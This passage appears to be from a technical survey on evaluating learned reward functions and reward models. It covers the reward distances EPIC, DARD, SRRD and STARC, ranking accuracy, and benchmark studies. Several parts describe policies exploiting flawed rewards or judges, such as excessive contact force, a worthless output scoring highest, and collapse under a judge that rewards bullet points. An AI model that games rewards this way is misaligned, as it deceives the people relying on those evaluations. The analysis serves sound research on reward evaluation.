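Tools can give model judges information that is hard to get from video, such as contact force, which a simulator can measure directly. One policy for scratching a patient's itch did well on the benchmark but at one point pressed on the arm with over 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. The researchers recommend giving judges such measurements. Their improved method does so and outperformed the method it was based on, but it also made four other changes, so it is unclear how much the measurements helped.

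A changed environment can make a hidden mistake visible to the same judge. If the owner plants flowers in front of the door, the robot will drive over them in full view of the camera. The reset action tested in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* was another change that exposed a weak reward. In *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025), however, a reward learned for landing a simulated spacecraft still trained a good policy after the researchers added wind. But adding wind can miss other mistakes, and Skalse's results on changed environments mean that passing one such test cannot guarantee passing the next.

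## Reward distances that ignore harmless differences

Judging a reward by training policies on it is slow and noisy. L2 error requires no training, but it counts differences that don't affect behaviour. A *reward distance* also requires no training. It puts the learned and true rewards into a standard form, then measures how far apart they are.

The idea is easiest to see for a language model that gives one answer to a prompt, because the zero point and scale of the scores don't affect which answer scores highest. So we can standardise each reward by subtracting the average score from each answer's score and dividing the results by their L2 norm. We then take half the L2 distance between the two standardised rewards, which gives a number from 0 to 1. The table shows this distance from the true rewards, (1, 0, 0, 0), for each of the four estimates in the earlier example.

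| Learned reward | L2 error | Standardised distance | Answer given |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4) | 0.8 | 0 | right |
| (1, 0, 0, −1.2) | 1.2 | 0.33 | right |
| (1, 0, 0, 1.2) | 1.2 | 0.52 | wrong |
| (0.45, 0.55, 0.55, 0.55) | 1.1 | 1 | wrong |

The first estimate is the true reward in different units and with a different zero point, so its distance is 0. The last is the true reward turned upside down. Here the standardised distance separates the good estimates from the bad ones, which neither L1 nor L2 error did, but it can't always separate them. The estimates (1, 0, 0, 0.99) and (1, 0, 0, 1.01) both have a distance of about 0.46, but only the second leads to a wrong answer.

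Subtracting the average is a simple case of *canonicalisation*, which replaces all rewards that differ only in some harmless way with the same representative. In tasks with many steps, the main harmless difference is potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward.

The resulting distance is a *pseudometric*. The distance from a reward to itself is zero, the distance from R₁ to R₂ is the same as from R₂ to R₁, and going through a third reward is never shorter than going directly (the triangle inequality). A metric also requires that only identical things have distance zero. A reward distance has to drop this requirement because it should give zero to different rewards that call for the same behaviour.

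### EPIC

Gleave and colleagues introduced the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC, which they believed was the first method to compare rewards quantitatively without training a policy. Its canonicalisation is

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

The states S and S′ and the action A are random, drawn from distributions the evaluator chooses. Shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the first term. Apart from a constant, it also lowers the average reward of steps that start in s′ by Φ(s′) and of steps that start in s by Φ(s). The second term therefore cancels the γΦ(s′), the third cancels the −Φ(s), and the fourth cancels the constant.

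Suppose a robot moves between a hall and a kitchen forever, with γ = 0.9. At each step it can stay or change rooms. The true reward is 1 for staying in the kitchen and 0 for the other three moves. With equal weight on both rooms, the average reward is 0 for steps that start in the hall, 0.5 for steps that start in the kitchen, and 0.25 for all steps. The canonical reward for staying in the kitchen is 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.725.

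Shaping this reward with a potential of 10 in the kitchen and 0 in the hall changes the reward to 9 for entering the kitchen, −10 for leaving it, and 0 for staying in either room. The three averages become 4.5, −5 and −0.25. The canonical reward for staying in the kitchen is still 0 + 0.9 × (−5) + 5 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.725, and the other three moves also keep their canonical rewards.

EPIC then takes the *Pearson distance* between the two canonical rewards, √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is their correlation over the evaluation distribution and does not depend on their units. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the evaluator uses the same distribution for both steps, this distance is half the L2 distance between the canonical rewards after each is divided by its own L2 norm. EPIC is therefore an L2 error between standardised rewards. The table compares EPIC with plain L1 error in the two rooms.

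| Learned reward | L1 error | EPIC distance |
|---|---|---|
| True reward plus the shaping above | 5 | 0 |
| 1 for every step that ends in the kitchen | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| 1 for staying in the hall | 0.5 | 0.88 |

The second reward has the same best policy as the true reward, which is to go to the kitchen and stay there. Its distance from the true reward is not zero because it ranks other policies differently. For example, a robot that changes rooms at every step earns reward half the time under the second reward but never under the true one.

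### How EPIC limits regret

Gleave and colleagues prove that the policy that is optimal for one reward cannot lose much under another if the two are close. If π* is optimal for the true reward R and π̂ for the learned reward R̂, then

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 16K · ‖R‖₂ · D(R̂, R)/(1 − γ),

where D is the EPIC distance and ‖R‖₂ is the L2 norm of the true reward. K is again a coverage constant, but here it has to hold at every single time step. With equal weight on all transitions, K is at most the number of states squared times the number of actions.

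The bound shows that regret goes to zero as the distance does, but it is much less useful for predicting regret. In the two rooms, K is 4 when the four moves have equal weight. Even if we average the norm over those moves, which makes it 0.5, the bound for the second reward in the table is 16 × 4 × 0.5 × 10 × 0.24, or about 77, although no policy there can lose more than 10. The distance would have to be below about 0.003 to guarantee a regret below 1.

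The bound also applies to environments the evaluator has never seen, provided the evaluation distribution covers the transitions the optimal policies make there. EPIC's formula does not involve transition probabilities. The grid rewards with and without a cliff have an EPIC distance of 0.27, even though they are indistinguishable in training without slipping.

### EPIC in the maze

In a simple task where a point moves along a line, Gleave and colleagues compared hand-written rewards, some of which differed only by shaping. EPIC gave these equivalent pairs a distance below 0.001. One alternative correlates the returns of whole episodes, much as earlier researchers had plotted true returns against learned ones. It gave an equivalent pair a distance of 0.56. Shaping changes each return by the potential of the starting state, so the returns of equivalent rewards are not perfectly correlated when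 episodes start in different places. A second alternative uses gradient descent to search for the closest equivalent reward. It gave an equivalent pair a distance of 0.58 because the search was inaccurate, and it took 31 hours to compute all the distances. EPIC took less than two hours, or 17 seconds at lower precision.

They then measured the distance from the true reward to each learned reward in the maze from the earlier training results. The columns use transitions from random actions, an expert, and a mixture of the two.

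| Reward | Random actions | Expert | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from numerical labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 |
| Adversarial inverse RL, states only | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| Adversarial inverse RL, states and actions | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.40 |

Of the four learned rewards, only the first two had produced good new policies. EPIC ranked the four in the same order under all three distributions, while the other two methods' results depended much more on the distribution. For instance, the closest-equivalent search measured the states-only reward as 96 times as far from the true reward as the comparison reward was under random actions, but only twice as far under the expert's actions.

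Mirage, the reward with one badly overvalued spot, is a serious exception. Under random actions its distance is smaller than that of any learned reward, although the policies trained on it were among the worst. Only the mixture reaches the spot often enough for the distance to reflect the error, because the expert gets the agent around the wall and the random actions then take it off the direct route. Evaluators therefore still need to check where the policy will go, even after standardising the reward. Gleave and colleagues recommend broad coverage of plausible transitions. Covering impossible ones wastes probability and raises K.

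### Transitions that cannot happen

EPIC draws S and S′ independently, so its formula uses the reward for jumping from any state to any other. This is harmless for a hand-written reward, but most of these jumps are missing from a learned reward's training data. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. A learned reward is likely to give this step an arbitrary value, and EPIC averages many such values into the canonical reward of every real step.

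Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance or DARD, uses a model of the environment to choose the next states:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)].

Here S′ is a state that can follow s, and S″ is a state that can follow s′. The shaping terms cancel as before. The last term can still pair states that do not follow each other, but those states are close together.

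Wulfe and colleagues tested both distances in two simulations. In Bouncing Balls, an agent has to reach a goal without hitting moving balls, and in Reacher, a robot arm has to reach a target. To check their explanation, they included a reward that equals a shaped version of the true reward on possible transitions and returns random noise on impossible ones. The distances in the table were computed on transitions from random actions.

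| Task | Reward | EPIC | DARD | Return of trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing Balls | True reward | 0 | 0 | 9.6 |
| Bouncing Balls | Noise on impossible transitions | 0.642 | 0 | 12.2 |
| Bouncing Balls | Learned from numerical labels | 0.690 | 0.028 | 12.0 |
| Bouncing Balls | Learned from comparisons | 0.697 | 0.110 | 10.8 |
| Reacher | True reward | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| Reacher | Noise on impossible transitions | 0.529 | 0 | 83.4 |
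| Reacher | Learned from numerical labels | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| Reacher | Learned from comparisons | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

In Reacher, EPIC puts the reward learned from comparisons slightly closer to the true reward than the one learned from labels, although the policy trained on the comparison reward earned less than half as much. DARD ranks the two correctly, but the gap between 0.050 and 0.064 barely reflects how different the policies are. The explanation is also supported by another reward, which Wulfe and colleagues trained on random pairs of states, including impossible ones. Its EPIC distance was only 0.014 in Bouncing Balls and 0.027 in Reacher.

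The results for Bouncing Balls are weaker evidence. The researchers gave the learned rewards an input, the squared distance between s and s′, that they expected to go wrong on impossible jumps. The returns are also a poor measure of reward quality there, because the policy trained on the true reward did worst. The other policies were trained on shaped rewards or imitations of them, which are probably easier to learn from.

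DARD depends on a good model and on an environment that stays the same. When Wulfe and colleagues replaced the true model with a learned one, most distances barely changed, but some were too low in Reacher with an expert's transitions. For example, the distance for the reward learned from labels fell from 0.184 to 0.143. DARD also works badly if all the steps available from a state earn nearly the same reward, as when a robot moves in tiny time steps and the reward is its distance to the goal. Comparing each step only with its neighbours then removes most of the signal and leaves the noise in the learned reward.

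EPIC can assign a large distance to rewards that differ only on impossible transitions. Whether this is a mistake depends on whether those transitions could become possible. A robot will never teleport, but a locked door may be open next week. In the case of the door, EPIC's large distance would be a valid warning if the learned reward has sensible values for steps through it.

### Transitions that nobody sampled

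Even possible transitions may be missing from the data. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) describes a 10 × 10 grid, which has at least 10,000 pairs of starting and next cells. An agent that can only move to a neighbouring cell makes fewer than 400 different transitions. If the evaluator has only a sample of rewards and cannot query the full function, EPIC's averages lack many of the rewards they need, and its usual estimate in effect counts each missing reward as zero.

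In a small simulation, the researchers took a reward on eight states, shaped it at random 1,000 times, and computed the canonical reward of one transition each time. With every transition sampled, the canonical reward was always the same, as it should be. With a third of the transitions missing, its standard deviation was 2.84, and with 77% missing it was 7.36, although the unshaped reward was only 1.

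Their Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance, SRRD, uses a longer formula:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S₁) − R(s, A, S₂) − γR(S₃, A, S₄) + γ²R(S₁, A, S₅) − γR(S₂, A, S₆) + γR(S₃, A, S₆) − γ²R(S₄, A, S₅)].

S₁ contains states that follow s′ in the data, and S₂ contains states that follow s. S₃ contains all the starting states in the data, and S₄ contains the states that follow them. S₅ contains states that follow those in S₁, and S₆ contains states that follow those in S₂. Most of the terms therefore average over steps that the data are likely to contain. The last two terms can include steps missing from the data, but some of their steps should be present because S₃ contains S₂ and S₄ contains S₁.

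Nyanhongo and colleagues bound the shaping that each method fails to remove, relative to the size of the rewards. If M is the largest potential and Z the largest unshaped reward, the bounds are M/Z for EPIC, 2M/3Z for DARD and M/3Z for SRRD. These bounds compare the methods' worst cases, not their actual errors, and their derivation assumes that hardly any steps are missing from the terms that follow the data. The error is also divided by the number of terms in each method's formula, which is eight for SRRD and four for the others, so the same amount of leftover shaping counts half as much for SRRD.

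The experiments are more convincing. On a 20 × 20 grid and a version of Bouncing Balls, the researchers sampled a reward and a shaped copy of it separately, and averaged the distance over 200 trials. SRRD needed the fewest samples to approach the correct distance of zero. When the agent could move only to neighbouring cells, fewer than 10% of all pairs were available, and EPIC did almost no better than comparing the rewards without canonicalisation.

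A distance must also separate rewards that differ, since a measure that always returned zero would have done just as well on that test. In a second experiment, Nyanhongo and colleagues used each distance to identify which agent a reward came from, based on the most similar rewards whose agents were known. They tried four kinds of reward in seven settings, including StarCraft II and hospital records. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of the 28 combinations and than DARD in 24. The gains were often a few percentage points, such as 75.8% against DARD's 70.0% with hand-written rewards on the grid. The study does not report how well SRRD predicts regret, which is a different task from identifying agents.

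### STARC

EPIC, DARD and SRRD aim to remove shaping and scale, but in a fixed environment a third change is harmless. Successor redistribution moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the action's average reward. Skalse and colleagues therefore propose Standardised Reward Comparison, or STARC, a family of distances with three steps:

1. Canonicalise each reward with a linear function c that gives two rewards the same result exactly when they differ only by shaping and redistribution.
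2. Divide the result by its size, using any norm n. (If the result is zero everywhere, leave it as it is.)
3. Measure the distance between the two standardised rewards, using any norm or any metric that stays within constant factors of one.

The simplest canonicalisation is *value-adjusted levelling*. The evaluator picks any fixed policy π, such as one that acts at random. If V(s) is the expected return from state s under π, then

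c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)],

where the average is over the states S′ that can follow action a. Reinforcement learning researchers know this quantity as the *advantage* of the action. It is the gain in expected return from taking a once and then following π, compared with following π from the start.

In the garden with the puddle, one parcel in five falls in. Driving down the path is worth 9 on average, whether the reward is 10 for a dry parcel and 5 for a wet one, or 0 and 45. If π chooses at random at the depot, the depot is worth (4 + 8.1)/2 = 6.05. Under both rewards, the advantage is then −2.05 for crossing the flower bed and +2.05 for turning onto the path, so the distance between the two rewards is zero. A reward that leaves out the flowers gives the crossing a return of 10, so the advantages become +0.95 and −0.95. Dividing each set of advantages by its size makes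 these the exact opposite of the true ones, and the L2 distance between the standardised rewards is 2, the maximum without EPIC's halving.

EPIC uses a closely related formula, which gives the canonical rewards we would get from value-adjusted levelling if we left out the average over S′ and computed V for a world in which every action sends the robot to a random state. In the two rooms, a robot acting at random is equally likely to be in either room next, so EPIC and value-adjusted levelling agree there.

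To compute V in a large environment, the evaluator can train a neural network to predict returns under the fixed policy, which only requires samples from the environment. Nyanhongo and colleagues object that this can be about as demanding as the policy training that reward distances are meant to avoid. Because the policy is fixed, the evaluator doesn't have to explore or search for better behaviour, but still needs a new estimate of V for every reward. Skalse and colleagues suggest computing V in a simpler environment. This would still remove shaping, but it could reintroduce differences caused by redistribution. If the simpler garden had even odds at the puddle, the path would be worth 7.5 under one of the two rewards above and 22.5 under the other.

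### Soundness and completeness

Skalse and colleagues judge a distance by the worst that can happen when someone improves a policy according to the wrong reward. In the garden with three routes, the true returns are 9 for the path, 6 for the lawn and 4 for the flower bed, and the learned returns are 9, 6 and 8. The path is best under both rewards, so a perfectly trained robot has no regret. But a robot that takes the path two times out of three and the lawn otherwise has a return of 8 under both rewards. Switching to the flower bed keeps its learned return at 8 but cuts its true return to 4, a loss of 4 of the 5 points between the best and worst policies.

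A distance d is *sound* if it limits every loss of this kind. There must be a constant U such that, for any two rewards and any two policies with J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁),

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂).

It is *complete* if a large distance always means that a large loss is possible. There must be a positive constant L such that, for any two rewards, some pair of policies with J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁) has

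J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≥ L · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂).

A sound distance has no false positives, because a small value guarantees a small loss, and a complete one has no false negatives.

Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC distance is both sound and complete. Soundness follows from applying the earlier bound on the largest single error to the two standardised rewards. The argument works for any two policies, not just optimal ones. Undoing the division by n multiplies the loss by the size of the canonical reward. That size is always within a constant factor of the difference between the best and worst policies' returns.

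The argument for completeness is geometric. A policy's return is linear in its discounted visits to each transition. If two standardised rewards are some distance apart, there is an angle between them, and we can change the visits in a direction that lowers the return under the first reward without changing the return under the second. The possible visit patterns form a solid shape, so there is always room for such a change, and its effect grows with the angle.

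All sound and complete distances must agree up to constant factors. Let W be the worst possible loss as a share of the range. If d₁ is complete, then L₁d₁ ≤ W, and if d₂ is sound, then W ≤ U₂d₂, so d₁ ≤ (U₂/L₁)d₂. Exchanging the two distances gives the reverse bound. Skalse and colleagues conclude that no distance is likely to improve substantially on STARC. Their conclusion holds for the form of the guarantee, but the constants depend on the environment and can be large, so two STARC distances may still rank a set of learned rewards differently.

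### Why EPIC is not sound

EPIC's regret bound contains the size of the true reward, ‖R‖₂, where soundness requires the range of returns. Redistribution can make the size enormous without affecting the range. Take the garden with the puddle, and subtract 1,000 from the reward for a dry parcel and add 4,000 to the reward for a wet one. Nothing changes on average, because 0.8 × (−1,000) + 0.2 × 4,000 = 0. Now do the same to the negative of the true reward:

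| | Flower bed | Dry parcel | Wet parcel | Average on the path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reward | 4 | −990 | 4,005 | 9 |
| Second reward | −4 | −1,010 | 3,995 | −9 |

The first reward sends the robot down the path and the second sends it over the flowers, so optimising the wrong one gives the worst possible result. But the huge rewards for dry and wet parcels are nearly the same in both, so the EPIC distance is close to zero, and larger values would bring it as close as we like. The regret bound still holds, because ‖R‖₂ is so large that the bound is at least as big as the loss. Skalse and colleagues prove that the same thing can happen in any environment.

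The STARC paper argues that a loss matters in proportion to what the agent could have gained, and this is clearly right in this garden. EPIC's answer would be reasonable in a garden where the robot could choose whether to drop the parcel in the puddle, because both rewards would make it drop the parcel every time. STARC ignores this agreement because it measures the rewards in only one environment.

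Gleave and colleagues say that no reward distance can bound regret from below in arbitrary environments. In their example, the next state is random whatever the agent does. If the reward doesn't depend on the action either, all policies earn the same, and regret is zero however different the two rewards are. STARC can still have a lower bound on regret because its canonicalisation changes with the environment. In this environment every advantage is zero, so the STARC distance between any two such rewards is also zero.

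EPIC can also separate two reward functions that rank policies the same way in every environment. Suppose only one action in one state earns any reward. The first reward function gives 1 if the agent then stays in that state and 0.1 if it moves to one particular other state, and the second swaps these values. Policies that take the action more often are better under both functions, whatever the transition probabilities, but the EPIC distance between the functions is above zero.

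### How closely the distances track regret

Skalse and colleagues compared 223 measures in their experiment on 49,152 pairs of rewards, the same pairs on which plain L1 and L2 distance did so badly. The table shows each method's correlation with regret when it uses the L2 norm throughout.

| Differences removed before measuring | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|
| None | 0.304 |
| Scale | 0.618 |
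| Scale and shaping (EPIC) | 0.778 |
| Scale and shaping, with a transition model (DARD) | 0.782 |
| Scale, shaping and redistribution (STARC) | 0.856 |

The distance tracks regret more closely with each kind of harmless difference that a method removes. Value-adjusted levelling did better than EPIC's canonicalisation for 40 of the 42 combinations of norms, so its advantage does not depend on one particular combination.

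The choice of norm still matters after standardisation. With L1 in place of L2 for both the division and the distance, STARC's correlation rises from 0.856 to 0.873. EPIC's canonicalisation is much more sensitive, and its correlation falls from 0.778 to 0.052 with a pair of L∞ norms, which depend only on the largest value. In that pair, the norm used for division ignores impossible transitions but the norm used for the distance counts them fully, so a single impossible transition can probably determine the result.

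L1 was the best unweighted norm for STARC in these experiments, but its gain over L2 was small, and Skalse and colleagues call the results indicative rather than conclusive. None of the rewards came from a learning algorithm. Regret was measured only for optimal policies, so the correlations do not directly test the theorems about arbitrary pairs of policies.

Skalse and colleagues tested sample-based estimates of the distance in Reacher, using value-adjusted levelling with L2 norms. The exact distance runs from 0 to 2. It should be 0 between the true reward and a shaped copy, but the estimate was 0.90. The estimated distance from the true reward was 1.26 for a reward with a second, less valuable target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negative of the true reward. The estimates still ranked these rewards in the expected order.

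Skalse and colleagues think the distances came out too large because the calculation adds up absolute values, which makes all noise positive. This explains the 0.90, but not the estimate for the negative of the true reward, which is below the correct distance of exactly 2. Noise that differs between the two estimated rewards would explain both errors. It makes equivalent rewards look less alike and opposite rewards less opposed, pulling every distance towards about 1.41, the value for unrelated rewards. An evaluator who gets 0.9 for a learned reward therefore can't tell whether the reward is wrong or the estimate is noisy. Measuring the distance from the true reward to a shaped copy of itself, as in this test, at least shows how large the noise is.

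All these distances need a second reward for comparison. In a benchmark this is the true reward, and if querying it is expensive, the triangle inequality allows a shortcut. Gleave and colleagues suggest building a proxy R_P whose EPIC distance from the true reward is at most ε. Then

D(R̂, R) ≤ D(R̂, R_P) + ε

for every learned reward R̂, and the evaluator can test any number of them against the proxy alone. But somebody has to query the true reward to establish ε in the first place. Outside a benchmark, the second reward can only be another learned one, and the distance between two learned rewards can be zero when both leave out the flowers.

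## Ranking accuracy and the language model that results

Developers of language models usually don't have the true reward that reward distances require, and they would like to avoid the rollout method, which requires a training run for every learned reward. They do have people's choices between answers, so they test most reward models by checking how well the scores agree with choices kept out of training.

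### Two measures of agreement

*Ranking accuracy* is the share of held-out pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher score. *Held-out likelihood* also depends on the difference between the two scores. It is the average of log P(preferred ≻ rejected) over the held-out pairs, using the Bradley–Terry probability, so it equals the training loss computed on new data, with the sign reversed.

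Suppose a reward model scores the preferred answer 1 point higher than the other answer in nine pairs out of ten, and 10 points lower in the last pair. Its accuracy is 90%. Its average log loss is (9 × 0.31 + 10)/10 = 1.28, which is worse than the 0.69 of a model that gives every answer the same score. The one confident mistake accounts for most of the loss, but it lowers the accuracy no more than a narrow mistake would.

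A reward model's likelihood is highest when its lead for one answer over another matches how often people prefer that answer, regardless of how much is at stake. If 99% of people prefer a slightly clearer sentence, the ideal lead is log(99/1), about 4.6. If only 60% prefer a safe answer because the rest miss that the alternative gives a dangerous dose of a medicine, the ideal lead is log(60/40), about 0.4. A reward model with the best possible likelihood would therefore give far more weight to the clearer sentence than to the safe dose.

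Most published benchmarks report accuracy, which can also be computed for judges that pick the better answer without scoring either one. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) makes the test harder by setting one right answer against three wrong ones on most of its 1,865 prompts, so guessing scores 25% on those prompts instead of 50%. A model that ranks the right answer above each wrong one 90% of the time, independently, gets only about 73% of these prompts right.

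### What accuracy leaves out

Ranking accuracy gives every mistake the same weight. In the garden with three routes, the true returns are 9 for the path, 6 for the lawn and 4 for the flower bed. A learned reward that wrongly puts the flower bed above the lawn ranks two of the three pairs correctly, and the robot still takes the path. If the learned reward instead puts the lawn above the path, it also ranks two pairs correctly, but the robot takes the lawn and the true return is 3 points lower on every delivery.

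With more options, accuracy can be nearly perfect while optimisation fails completely. In the example of 1,000 outputs where one worthless output has the highest learned reward, the learned reward misranks only the 999 pairs that include that output, out of 499,500. Its accuracy is therefore 99.8%, but the policy that maximises it always gives the worthless output. Conversely, a reward that ranks the best output first and all the others in reverse order has an accuracy of only 0.2%, yet the policy that maximises it has no regret.

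A reward model's measured accuracy also depends on whose answers are in the test. In an experiment in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025), one of five reward models was the most accurate on answers from a public dataset (76.2%) but the least accurate on answers from the language model about to be trained (58.7%). Training uses only answers from that language model.

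The labels themselves are sometimes wrong. If a share q of the labels is wrong at random, a reward model that ranks a share a of the pairs correctly has a measured accuracy of

a(1 − q) + (1 − a)q.

If a random q = 25% of the labels are wrong, a perfect reward model scores 75%, and two models with true accuracies of 90% and 80% score 70% and 65%. Random mistakes leave the two models in the right order but halve the gap between them, so an evaluator needs at least four times as many pairs to detect it. This much noise is realistic. Casper and colleagues cite agreement rates of 63% to 77%, which imply that each labeller is wrong about 13% to 25% of the time, if two labellers make independent mistakes at the same rate.

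Mistakes that labellers share are worse, because they can reverse the order of the reward models. If the labellers favour long answers regardless of content, a reward model with the same bias will score higher than one that judges the content correctly.

### Three tests of the benchmarks

Accuracy may still predict the quality of the resulting language model well in practice, where reward models are rarely as perverse as the ones in these examples. Several groups have tested this by optimising against many reward models and comparing the results with the reward models' benchmark scores.

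Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models from the same language model and preference data, flipping a different share of the labels for each. Each reward model served in turn as the true reward, with the other nine as learned rewards. For each of the 90 combinations, they measured accuracy on RewardBench, a widely used benchmark. They also measured how much true reward the policy gained from training on the learned reward, as a share of what it would have gained from training on the true reward.

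Malik and colleagues used reward models of many different origins. For best-of-N, the open language model Tulu 3 8B SFT generated 16 answers to each question in seven tests of maths, coding, knowledge and other skills, and each of 113 reward models was used to select the highest-scoring answer. For reinforcement learning, they used the PPO algorithm to train the same language model with each of 17 reward models, then tested the resulting models on nine tasks.

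In the third study, *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called CARB from 8,576 prompts about ten cultures, covering everyday knowledge, values, safety and language. They compared it with M-RewardBench, a translation of RewardBench into other languages. They used 20 reward models for best-of-N and 17 for reinforcement learning, and tested the resulting policies on three multilingual tests of cultural and factual knowledge.

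| Benchmark | Study | Link with best-of-N results | Link with reinforcement learning results |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Wen and colleagues | Spearman 0.75 | Spearman 0.61 |
| RewardBench 2 | Malik and colleagues | Pearson 0.87 | only at the low end |
| M-RewardBench | Zhang and colleagues | weak | r² below 0.1 |
| CARB | Zhang and colleagues | strong | r² above 0.6 |

The statistic r² is the share of the variation in one quantity that a linear function of the other explains. An r² below 0.1 means a correlation weaker than about 0.32, and an r² above 0.6 means one stronger than about 0.77.

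In the reinforcement learning experiments of Malik and colleagues, the policy (the language model being trained) averaged 54.1 on the nine tasks before training. Training with reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark raised that average to about 60, so a better score within that range made little difference. Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly helped. These came from a different *lineage*, since their developers had built them on Llama Instruct models and the policy was a Tulu model. Training the reward model and the policy on different prompts also hurt performance. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own language model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

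### Similar scores and a collapse

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared only two reward models, but tracked the policy during training. Both were *generative* reward models, which are language models that write out their reasoning before naming the better answer. They had almost the same accuracy on three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Accuracy of Qwen3-14B | Accuracy of RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
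| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% |
| PPE-Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% |

Lai and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, with each judge. The learned reward rose steadily in both runs. With Qwen3-14B as the judge, the policy also kept improving on tests of general ability, science, coding and instruction following, but with RRM-32B its average score on those tests collapsed.

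Their explanation is that RRM-32B often picks the right answer for the wrong reason. In their example, someone has frozen during a presentation and wants support. The judge correctly prefers a comforting answer to a clinical one, but its stated reason is that the comforting answer uses bullet points. A policy trained by such a judge could learn to write bullet points instead of comforting the user. RRM-32B gave unsound reasons for 59.0% of its correct verdicts on HelpSteer3, 36.7% on RewardBench 2 and 62.4% on PPE-Preference. The figures for Qwen3-14B were 40.0%, 20.1% and 36.9%.

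Because only two judges were compared, many other differences between them could explain the collapse. For example, the judge that worked belongs to the same family as the policy, so the result also fits the finding about lineage. The measure of sound reasoning also has a weakness, since a language model, Gemini-3-Pro, wrote the reference reasons and checked the judges' reasons against them. When Gemini-3-Pro acted as the judge, it had the lowest rates of unsound reasons of all the models tested, between 1.6% and 5.6%. It may be the best judge, but some of its advantage could come from agreeing with itself.

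Training provides somewhat better evidence. When Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B further, rewarding it only for correct verdicts, its accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but its rate of unsound reasons also rose, from 40.0% to 46.9%. When they rewarded only correct verdicts with sound reasons, accuracy rose to 76.3% and the rate of unsound reasons fell to 29.2%. They report that judges trained the second way also led to better policies.

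### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from how the reward models differ. The ten in Wen and colleagues' study differed only in the share of flipped labels, so the less accurate ones were mostly noisier versions of the more accurate ones. Public reward models also differ in base model, training data and biases, and two with the same accuracy can make quite different mistakes.

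Even in the simpler setting, equal accuracy did not mean equal results. Wen and colleagues worked out what to expect if the learned reward were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. They solved their equations numerically, but there is a simple solution. Of each extra point of learned reward, the share that is true reward is

cos²(π(1 − accuracy)),

where π is the number 3.14…, not a policy. The share is 90% at an accuracy of 90%, 50% at 75% and only 10% at 60%. Several reward models did not fit this pattern. When the model trained on unflipped labels served as the true reward, the true reward hardly fell under heavy best-of-N selection. When a model trained with 15% of its labels flipped took that role, the true reward fell for nearly all the others, including some of similar accuracy.

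The correlation also depends on how widely the reward models vary in quality. Any sensible test can separate a very bad reward model from a good one, so a study with many bad ones will report a high correlation. The 113 reward models in the best-of-N experiment covered a wide range of scores. Choosing between the three best models on a leaderboard is much harder than the correlation of 0.87 suggests.

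The contrast between CARB and M-RewardBench comes mostly from their subject matter. CARB tests cultural knowledge, as did the tests of the trained policies, while M-RewardBench tests general abilities. Wen and colleagues found the same effect with best-of-N, where results on maths had a correlation of 0.61 with accuracy on maths prompts but only 0.24 to 0.34 with accuracy on other kinds of prompt. With reinforcement learning the pattern disappeared, and the correlation for maths prompts was only 0.15. Wen and colleagues suggest that different kinds of prompt influence each other during training. CARB's advantage may also be slightly inflated, because GPT-4o helped to write its prompts and later graded answers in two of the three tests of the trained policies.

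Malik and colleagues reported the best version of each policy from any point in training, over a range of training settings. This is a reasonable way to find out what a reward model can achieve, but it can hide failures, because a policy that improves and then collapses gets the score it had before the collapse. A developer who can't recognise the best version without the tests will end up with a worse policy.

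Better test data helps only a little. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, using five answers per prompt instead of two raised the correlation with best-of-N results from 0.635 to 0.656. When they simulated noisy labelling with a fixed number of comparisons, more answers per prompt still helped for best-of-N, with quickly diminishing returns, but brought no significant advantage for PPO. Replacing RewardBench's answers with answers from the policy's own base model did not consistently help either. Calibration, which measures whether predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, had almost no relationship with the results.

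### How training uses the scores

Studies by Wen and colleagues and by Malik and colleagues found that benchmark accuracy predicted best-of-N results better than reinforcement learning results, although Zhang and colleagues found that CARB was strongly linked to both. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so, as Razin and colleagues point out, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it, however small the gaps between scores. Policy-gradient reinforcement learning also uses the size of the gaps.

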